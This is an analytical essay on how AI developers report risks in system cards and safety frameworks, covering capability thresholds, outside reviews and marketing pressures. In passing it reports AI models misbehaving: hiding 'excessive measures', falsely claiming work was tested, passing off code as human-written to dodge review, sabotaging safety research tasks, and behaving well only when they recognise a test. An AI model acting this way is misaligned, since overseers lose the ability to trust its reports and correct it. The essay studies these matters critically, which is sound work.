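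Protection from lawsuits would not have kept Fable 5 online. A government can't sensibly promise to ignore reports of danger, because acting on them is much of the reason for collecting them, but it can promise to follow a known procedure. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique, it would have scored low on the first two, which would have given officials a reason to allow days for a fix instead of minutes.

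Anthropic drafted that scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so companies would be writing the test for when a government should worry about them. Warner wants Congress to set the process by law. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute makes the process transparent and fair. Such a law would probably make developers more candid with officials than a safe harbour alone would, because they would know what is likely to happen after they report a problem.

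### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could start by reading the complaint in each lawsuit against an AI developer and recording whether the plaintiffs quoted a system card and what they used it to prove: that the company knew of a danger, made a false claim or tested too little. They could then follow each case to see whether the judge relied on the quotation. The fear of liability would look justified if developers with detailed cards faced more suits per million users or paid more to settle similar ones, and exaggerated if plaintiffs won mostly with chat logs and advertisements.

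Discovery in a lawsuit could produce better evidence, including drafts of system cards, although companies can usually withhold their lawyers' advice. The most telling evidence would be an instruction not to run a test because of what it might reveal.

The administration's records from the week of 9 June would show whether officials relied on Amazon's report, the dispute over access to Mythos, or Anthropic's public statements in deciding to act. Researchers could also compare what each developer published about hacking before and after the order. If OpenAI and Google, having seen what happened to a rival, began to publish fewer cyber results but kept the same level of detail on other risks, that would be good evidence that the episode had led them to disclose less.

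## Whether capability thresholds discourage clear findings

A developer's own safety framework may give its staff a reason to avoid an awkward test result by running a weak test or calling a mixed result inconclusive. Under a framework, a clear finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold can force the company to delay a launch, restrict who uses the model or spend months on security. An unclear finding may require none of these steps.

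The best evidence of this pressure comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky helped devise safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, published in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing its next thresholds, for weapons and for automated AI research, within two years. Staff generally took the old policy to require protecting such models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would have done the public little good.

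Karnofsky, Anthropic's policy lead, wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, but he doesn't think it made any unreasonable calls. His post was partly a defence of dropping the old commitments, so he had a reason to stress the harm they did, though the admission is still striking from someone in his role.

### How a threshold can reward a weak test

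Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. If it is, a thorough test would detect the danger 90 per cent of the time and a weak test 30 per cent of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. Safeguards would remove the danger but cost the developer $100 million. If the developer releases a dangerous model without them, it loses $30 million on average, and other people lose far more.

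If the framework requires safeguards only when a test shows danger, a developer that uses the thorough test has a 45 per cent chance of paying for safeguards and a 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without them. The expected cost is 0.45 × $100 million + 0.05 × $30 million, or $46.5 million. With the weak test, it is 0.15 × $100 million + 0.35 × $30 million, or $25.5 million, which is $21 million less.

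Cheaper safeguards would reverse the incentive to avoid clear findings. So would a rule that requires safeguards unless a test has ruled out the danger, because a weak test can't rule it out and a developer who relied on one would always have to pay for the safeguards.

| Rule and cost of safeguards | Expected cost with a weak test | Expected cost with a thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if a test shows danger, $100 million | $25.5 million | $46.5 million |
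| Safeguards only if a test shows danger, $20 million | $13.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Safeguards unless a test rules danger out, $100 million | $100 million | $46.5 million |

Under the first kind of rule, the developer prefers the weak test whenever safeguards would cost it more than its share of the harm. The second kind works only if someone other than the developer decides whether a test was good enough. Anthropic's old policy was the second kind because it required stronger protection for any model the company had not yet determined to be far enough below a threshold. But Anthropic made that determination itself, and Karnofsky still felt the pressure.

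### Where developers have discretion

Testers first decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. A model with poor tools, few attempts or no extra training can look much weaker than it is. The complaint about OpenAI's fine-tuning tests in 2025 was of this kind. With GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI made the stricter choice of publishing cyber results for the version available to approved security workers, which can do more than the one ordinary customers get.

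The developer also decides which version of the model to test and when an update is big enough to need new tests. According to Gallagher, Google commits in its framework to new evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google decides what counts as material, and it first defended its updated Deep Think mode by pointing to tests of an older model.

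Developers also choose the pass mark. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. One score just inside the limit proves nothing, and xAI may have trained the model to lie less, which was the limit's purpose. But xAI chose both the 50 per cent limit and the models it applied to.

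Finally, someone has to interpret mixed results, usually a group inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, complained in early 2025 that existing tests were not demanding enough to confirm serious risks as well as rule them out. Developers can rule out a risk when a model fails an easy test, but a high score doesn't show that the model could help with a real attack. Once models start to pass, developers have to run harder and slower studies, and even these may not settle the matter.

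### "Cannot rule out" and "did not demonstrate"

Developers can treat an uncertain result as a reason to apply safeguards or as a reason not to. Anthropic chose to apply them in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3 while saying it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's longer report defined the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, so Anthropic could neither rule out nor confirm that the model had reached the threshold.

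Anthropic added filters to block dangerous answers about such weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. It kept the right to remove these protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. By February 2026, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky still saw neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good enough case that it was low. A developer that had waited for proof of high risk before adding the protections would have gone without them for at least nine months.

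OpenAI took the second approach in its statement on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. The company said the model "did not demonstrate" the ability to work alone for long periods, and therefore did not need certain safeguards. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

| Model | The developer's wording | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, on weapons | "We have not yet determined" whether it needs the protections | Applied them |
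| GPT-6 Astra, on hacking, before its final rating | "We cannot rule out" the critical level | Tightened security and paused some internal work |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, on working alone | "Did not demonstrate" the ability | Judged the extra safeguards unnecessary |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on automating research | Ruling it out is "becoming increasingly difficult" | Ruled it out, but published a report on sabotage risk anyway |

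Anthropic's policy would have required an account of misalignment risks if Opus 4.6 had crossed the capability threshold. The company decided that the model had not, but it had already promised to write sabotage reports on all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did much of the same work anyway. That is a reasonable way to deal with a threshold that nobody can measure well, although it depends on the company volunteering to write the reports.

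### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of then failing to apply safeguards its framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking such a promise can now be illegal.

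OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which OpenAI interpreted as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Proxy tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

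The Midas Project thought OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, did not find the same documents ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. Gallagher also points out that OpenAI wrote at the start of the safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

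OpenAI was open about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability. It gave the model its highest cyber rating up to then and later described it as the first it had "treated as" high, which suggests some caution about the evidence. The dispute is about the second condition, where OpenAI took a lack of evidence as clearance. The critics have the better argument there, because a company that can't measure an ability well has little basis for concluding that a model lacks it, especially when an earlier model was already strong.

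California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Unless the state brings a case, the public may never learn whether officials looked into the complaint. Gallagher notes that no independent body existed to resolve the disagreement before the model shipped.

The dispute also shows how the law can make vague thresholds more attractive. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which only have to choose their own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. But a breach is harder to establish when the plan is vague, because the company can argue about what it meant. If OpenAI's defence succeeds, other developers will have good reason to leave their thresholds ambiguous.

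### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic went further than most developers in letting outsiders examine its conclusions. METR published four reviews of its risk documents in 2026, and none endorsed without qualification what Anthropic had written about the thresholds that are hardest to measure.

In March METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. In May it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of staff, because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had focused on full automation and missed the risk that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In both cases METR wrote one review of the existing report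 and another of a revised version that it expected Anthropic to publish, which suggests that outside criticism can improve a document even when the reviewer cannot require changes.

The third review, published in October, covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers would probably never have seen a review that Anthropic vetoed.

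METR had much better access for the fourth review, in November, and concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report had put the speed-up below two, the figure in Anthropic's policy, but METR thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low, so "below two" was defensible. It also kept Anthropic on the less demanding side of its own cutoff, and the public report left out how close the estimate was to two.

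The August report also contains evidence against the suspicion that thresholds discourage clear findings. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but was won over by how much new and sometimes alarming information Anthropic published without being obliged to.

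### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

Capability thresholds do not always stop developers from reporting bad news. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have crossed the company's highest threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions.

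On 1 September OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite verdict. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

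OpenAI accepted the rating and delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, although it could have called the evidence promising but inconclusive. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert trials it described covered one browser and one operating system. Few outsiders could have contradicted OpenAI if it had used this gap to avoid the rating.

The delay was fairly short, however. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, two days after the verdict and 27 days after its first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a "Critical" model once it judges that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Some of the security work would have happened without the rating, because OpenAI had already paused certain training for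 two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's November declaration

Anthropic changed both its threshold for automated research and the consequences of crossing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, compares the old and new policies. The old policy had two relevant thresholds. The first was crossed if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The second was a dramatic acceleration of progress, which could lead to a pause.

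In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both earlier thresholds with a single one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Crossing it commits the company to pursue goals in a published roadmap, and Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments". Anthropic still recommends a strong safety argument at that point, but only as something the whole industry should adopt.

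*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by July the policy counted the threshold as met if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI was plausibly the cause. In early November the company told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

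Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Relying on expected progress let Anthropic declare the threshold met without saying that its August report had been wrong.

With a threshold like this, a company could truthfully describe the same situation as a twofold or a tenfold speed-up, depending on whether it measures overall progress or how fast its researchers work. In Cotra's rough calculation, doubling overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power supplies the rest and hasn't sped up. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra guesses about ten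 times, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

### Has declaring become cheaper?

These declarations refute the strongest form of the suspicion, that developers will never admit crossing a threshold. They fit a milder version very well, in which developers seem willing to report a crossing when they can put the safeguards in place, and more reluctant when the only honest response would be to stop. Anthropic applied ASL-3 under its old, stricter policy because those protections were demanding but achievable. OpenAI needed a few weeks to prepare Astra. The pressure Karnofsky described concerned safeguards that Anthropic could not build in time.

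Anthropic made its November statement about nine months after removing most of the penalty for doing so. Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once Anthropic stopped attaching excessive consequences to particular conclusions, and this evidence suggests he was right. Making the statement in a securities filing may also have helped. Investors can sue a company that omits an important risk from such a filing, so this time Anthropic had a legal reason to declare early.

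More honest findings may do less to reduce danger if they lead to little action. Williams and Freund worry that when a company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release, its report will never attract the attention a pause would have. They still prefer such a report to a commitment the company would not have kept. Gallagher takes the harsher view that companies that write their own rules and judge their own compliance will end up with the weakest rules. The example above suggests a compromise in which the first response to crossing a threshold is manageable, such as better monitoring or a delay of some weeks, and someone outside the company decides whether to pause.

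### Outside testers and the verdict

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic in November, but could not change the verdict. Giving an outside tester that power would be the best way to test whether developers soften their findings. The tester and the developer could each rate the same model before seeing the other's rating. If developers' ratings were consistently milder, and the gap was widest at the thresholds with the most burdensome consequences, the suspicion would be well founded. If the gap was about the same at every threshold, the two sides probably just disagreed about the evidence.

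Developers could also register their tests in advance, including the threshold score, the number of attempts and the rule for a mixed result. Researchers could then see whether anyone changed the threshold after learning the score. With enough models, they could also compare how many results fall just below the threshold and just above it. If the threshold were 50, many scores of 49 and very few of 51 would be suspicious. But a developer might also have retrained a model that scored 51, so researchers would need the earlier scores as well.

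Letting outside testers decide the verdict won't help much if the developer still chooses them and writes the threshold. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably pass Anthropic on its thin Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company wrote it to be easy to pass. Gallagher takes American accounting as a model, where a separate body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to fix the best standards now. That is a fair objection to writing pass marks into a statute, but a weaker one to letting an expert body revise them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants to go at least as far as Gallagher. According to Kahn, he called in September for the frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them.

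## Whether system cards are written to sell

Even if outside auditors decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, the developer would still write the system card and choose what readers see first. It usually publishes the card on launch day, when potential customers, investors and journalists are forming opinions of the model. The card therefore gives them benchmark scores and striking stories as well as reporting risks. Samadi describes the difficulty of naming capabilities "without turning capability into advertisement".

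### Scores and stories

Some results serve both purposes. A high score on a hacking test gives officials evidence of a danger and gives a security company a reason to pay for the model. Other results are useful mainly for publicity. After Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) turned the benchmark table into the headline that Mythos led 17 of 18 comparisons. Its median lead on those 17 was 13.1 points.

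The press also likes a good story, and two days after the card came out, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given Claude 20 hours of psychiatry. The psychiatrist's assessment takes up about three pages of the card. The experiment is interesting, but it doesn't help a hospital or a bank decide whether the model is safe to use.

The desire for publicity can make a card longer without adding much on safety, because benchmark results take fairly little work to include. Developers already run benchmarks to see how training is going, and each one adds a chart and a few paragraphs. A trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology takes much longer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card has 15 pages on ordinary capabilities and 13 on chemical and biological risks. Two months later, in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the capabilities section had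 nearly quadrupled in length, while the section on chemical and biological risks had grown by only three pages.

Length can also reassure readers more than it should. Samadi says Meta's report on its Muse Spark model is so comprehensive that readers may feel confident before they understand the limits of its comparisons. Short summaries can mislead in another way. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because of its score for persuasion, and Samadi thinks readers may remember the label but forget how OpenAI arrived at it.

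Safety sections are probably thin for reasons besides marketing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, many of them free. Over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65 per cent covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Many of these developers had little to sell, so habit or the extra work of safety testing must explain some of the gap.

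### Mythos Preview and the "bomb shelter"

Mythos Preview is the best test of the claim that system cards are written to sell, because Anthropic wrote a very long card for a model that most people couldn't buy. The card was 244 pages long at launch, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave access only to selected partners, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic noted in the card that its safety framework did not require this restriction.

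Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman, of OpenAI, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's approach to Claude Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then saying, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

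The justification is that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities, and some might be less careful. Defenders needed time to fix their software first, and they were unlikely to hurry without good evidence that the threat was real.

If Anthropic's warning was mainly advertising, the company had probably exaggerated the danger and would sell much the same model after getting the publicity. It would also have kept embarrassing results out of the system card. If the warning was sincere, competitors should have reached similar abilities within months, and Anthropic would have waited for safeguards before selling anything comparable.

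| Question | Marketing reading | Warning reading | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the danger real? | Exaggerated | Rivals reach it within months | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in September |
| When would Anthropic sell a similar model? | After the publicity | After building safeguards | Nine weeks later, with new safeguards |
| Would the card embarrass Anthropic? | Hardly at all | Yes, where results were bad | It included reckless behaviour and ordinary failures |

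Events have supported the warning on the first point. Ding notes that shortly after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the restricted-access programme for security work that it had begun in February. Little more than four months after Altman's remark became news, OpenAI opened the Astra card with a very similar claim about its own model. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger, but it does not refute Altman's description of the announcement as marketing, since an accurate warning can also be very effective marketing.

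The second point is less clear. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable* accuses Anthropic of "Barnum tactics", after the circus showman, for attracting attention with a model too dangerous to release and then selling it to the public in June. The accusation overlooks what Anthropic changed. Fable 5 belongs to a newer model, only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and its classifiers pass requests about hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also written in April that it was developing safeguards for a general release. Still, flyingpenguin fairly asks why Anthropic didn't wait two months and announce the model and its safeguards together. Announcing early was justified only if it gave defenders useful time, which depends on how many flaws the partners fixed in those two months.

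Anthropic began its alignment section with embarrassing results, describing cases in which the model acted recklessly. The passage, reproduced in a forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, says the model took "excessive measures" on difficult tasks and that, in rare cases, earlier versions apparently tried to hide them. This is good but not conclusive evidence of candour, because describing a model as overly resourceful also makes it sound powerful.

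Mundane failures are better evidence that the cards aren't written to sell. In both cards, Anthropic gives examples of the model falling short of the company's own researchers. In the June card, these include Claude saying it had tested some work from end to end when it hadn't, and trying to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. A company trying to impress customers who might use the model for programming would not choose these examples.

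The best evidence for Altman's reading is the material that defenders didn't need. The card has only seven pages on hacking, because Anthropic put the details in a separate technical post. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the card's contents to be legitimate but skipped its cyber section as the wrong place to learn what the model could do. Anthropic gave 20 pages to "Impressions", a new section of striking or amusing outputs chosen by its staff, including a subsection on how the model responds when someone keeps typing "hi". Anthropic's reason is that formal tests miss much of a model's character, which may be true, but the section also makes the model seem likeable.

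Anthropic's warning was therefore largely accurate and probably also good for business. The need to alert defenders justifies the announcement and the technical post, but it explains little of what is in the 244-page system card.

### How the pages divide

Page counts give a rough idea of how much of a system card is marketing. The Future of Life Institute made a similar count in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and found 122 pages in the Claude 4 card, with 10.5 on safety evaluations and 36 on frontier risks.

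The table below divides three cards from 2026 by section. "Capability" covers ordinary benchmarks and notes on how the developer ran them. "Safety" covers misuse, severe risks, hacking, alignment and bias. "Other" is everything else, including covers, contents lists, introductions, usage notes, model welfare and "Impressions". Appendices go with the subject they support. The last column gives the number of pages under headings that name limitations or shortcomings. In Anthropic's cards, those pages are also part of the safety total.

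| Card | Pages | Capability | Safety | Other | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 245, after a correction | 18 (7%) | 146 (60%) | 81 (33%) | About 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May) | 7 | 1 (14%) | 2 (29%) | 4 (57%) | One sentence, referring to another card |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | 319 | 60 (19%) | 202 (63%) | 57 (18%) | About 6 |

Safety takes up about three-fifths of the pages in each of Anthropic's cards, so benchmarks haven't displaced it. The share given to capabilities rose from 7 per cent in April to 19 per cent once Anthropic had a model to sell to everyone, as would be expected if the cards were marketing. But if "Impressions" counts as promotion, the April figure is 16 per cent and most of the rise disappears.

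The limitations column understates how much Anthropic writes about limitations because it counts pages by their headings. The June card also has a 36-page section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, much of it about whether the model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Counting those pages would make the figure much higher.

Marketing can't explain why Google DeepMind wrote so little about safety in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, since benchmarks fill only one page. The company even passed up possible publicity by withholding the scores from its extra hacking tests.

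Developers can also advertise outside the system card. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* announced scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Counting only the claims in the system card would miss these. xAI claimed "state-of-the-art performance" in the first sentence of its Grok 4.20 card, dated the same day as the Mythos Preview card, but organised the results sections around risks. That card is still very short, so leaving out advertising doesn't by itself make a safety report thorough.

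### Bad news below a good headline

A page count also doesn't measure slanted emphasis. A developer can report a bad result in full on page 129 and leave it out of the summary, which is all that most customers and journalists read. In its review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Simula accuses Anthropic of something close to this.

The researchers point to three results that got worse. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The third result was that the model handled the risk of self-harm less well. Anthropic reported all three results in the card, but quietly and, in Simula's words, "beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers call this the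 clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

Simula's complaint is weakest when applied to Anthropic's executive summary. On the third page, the company acknowledges "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and adds that changes to the standing instructions in its Claude app have largely dealt with them.

On prompt injection, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 is broadly comparable to its two predecessors and mentions the best result yet on one outside test. It says the model scored between the two predecessors on coding and computer use, which is an accurate but favourable way of saying that it did worse than one of them.

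Simula's complaint is strongest on sabotage. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in alignment and slightly behind Mythos Preview, but doesn't mention the sevenfold increase. The summary should have included that result and the underlying rates, because it came from an outside tester and because whether a model will undermine safety research is one of the main things an alignment assessment has to establish. Anthropic may have left it out because a behaviour can become seven times more common and still be rare, and because the company ran many other alignment tests.

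Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem affects the leading developers generally. OpenAI handled one such regression better in the card for its next generation, Astra, which opens with seven points about safety. Four report improvements and one announces wider monitoring, but the first is about the model's "Critical" hacking ability, and the fifth is that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. The bad news reached people outside the safety field when Patience (2026) put the decline in monitorability beside the benchmark scores in the opening paragraph of *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note for the technology market.

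Similarly, the summary of Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the higher estimate of misalignment risk from Anthropic's August report, just before describing the company's strongest cyber results so far.

Simula also objected to a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 that made the model perform worse on some advanced AI development work without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* complained that the card put the damaging part of the safety story "under the fold" and gave more prominence to the safeguards that users could see. By the time Simula published, Anthropic had already replaced the hidden safeguard. Since 11 June, two days after launch, the model has instead switched to an Opus model for this work, and the Claude app notifies the user of the switch. Specialists had evidently found the passage in the card, so even a badly placed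 disclosure was much more useful than none.

### Could marketing pay for safety reporting?

Some people see a card's commercial value as a reason for hope. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a system card that developers would keep updating with a model's hazards and fixes, partly as a way of "building trust and demonstrating industry leadership". On this view, it hardly matters that a card helps sell the model if the sales pay for testing and writing that wouldn't otherwise happen.

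Marketing gives a developer a reason to publish safety sections only if they earn more in sales than they cost, because the developer could publish the benchmarks without them. Suppose the benchmark section costs $1 million and earns $5 million in sales, while the safety sections cost $3 million and earn $1 million. The benchmarks alone make a profit of $4 million and the full card makes $2 million, so a developer publishing for marketing would have a reason to drop the safety sections.

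Now suppose that frank safety sections make customers more willing to believe the benchmarks, which then bring in $8 million. The full card makes a profit of $5 million, and the developer does best to publish all of it. In this example, the safety sections are worth including only if they add more than $2 million to what the benchmarks bring in.

Even then, developers with marketing in mind will favour some safety results over others. They are likely to be most willing to fund tests of dangers that are also selling points, such as hacking, and least willing to fund tests of things customers don't want to think about. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Exposes Critical Safety Reporting Gap* reports that Stanford's researchers found only one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, with consistent results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks they track. Most leading models had no results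 for fairness, security or human agency, although there is no such shortage for ordinary capability benchmarks.

Anthropic's cards don't fit this prediction well. The Mythos Preview card has 91 pages on alignment and only seven on hacking, the ability that made the model famous. Anthropic's customers may value evidence that a model behaves well, which would support the hopeful view. Or its staff may write the alignment pages regardless of what customers think, which would suggest that the pages depend on who works there.

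A developer's internal records could distinguish between these explanations by showing who asked for each section, which department paid for it, and whether sales or communications staff moved a result into or out of the summary. Cards for models that a company uses only internally would also help. If their safety sections were as full as those for released models, marketing could not be the main reason for writing them. Mythos Preview is close to being such a model, but Anthropic had partners to supply and a public release to prepare for.

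Researchers could test the framing without a developer's help. They could give people a card without its summary, ask them to pick the ten most important safety results, and check how many appear in the developer's summary. If summaries left out bad results much more often than equally important good ones, Simula's criticism would apply well beyond one card. Researchers could also show corporate buyers the same benchmarks with and without a frank safety section and ask what they would pay for the model. If the frank section raised the price by more than it cost to produce, a developer could fund it as marketing.

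## Whether customers, governments and insurers reward detail

Corporate buyers might tell a researcher that they would pay more for a model with frank safety documentation, and then choose one on price and performance. Their purchases, the documents governments demand and the prices insurers charge are better evidence of whether they reward detail. Most of these groups seem to want either proof that a system card exists or information that a public card doesn't contain.

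### What customers say and what they buy

Companies worry about AI's mistakes and say they would spend money to reduce the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites a survey in which some 60 per cent of business leaders admitted deliberately slowing their use of AI because it might make errors. In another survey, over 90 per cent wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it.

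Neither finding is about system cards. Buyers value reassurance, but they can also get it by trying the model on their own work, buying insurance or insisting on enforceable contract terms.

A long card may not be what a buyer needs. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that technical reports of more than 50 pages are useful to AI researchers but can be hard for anyone else to read, and that a document written to satisfy regulators may give little practical help to a company deploying the model. A model can also behave differently once a customer combines it with other software. A hospital that adds patient records and its own filters needs to know how the whole system behaves, which the developer can't test in advance. The hospital may use the card to decide which models to try, but it will probably choose which one to buy based on its own trial.

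Anthropic publishes very long cards and has grown very fast, but this is weak evidence that customers reward detail, because its models also improved a great deal in that time and the whole market was growing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the previous 12 months. Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI rose by over 300 per cent in 2025.

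The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't support the argument either. Revenue rose by about 144 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47 per cent from the second to the third. Growth slowed just after the company published its longest card, for Claude Fable 5, but the card isn't a sensible explanation for either the slowdown or the earlier growth.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives more plausible explanations for the weaker quarter: customers disliked several Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable had problems with data retention (how long Anthropic keeps what customers send it). These are one observer's guesses, but all three concern the product and its terms. A clear paragraph on data retention may affect sales more than 36 pages on how reliable an alignment assessment is.

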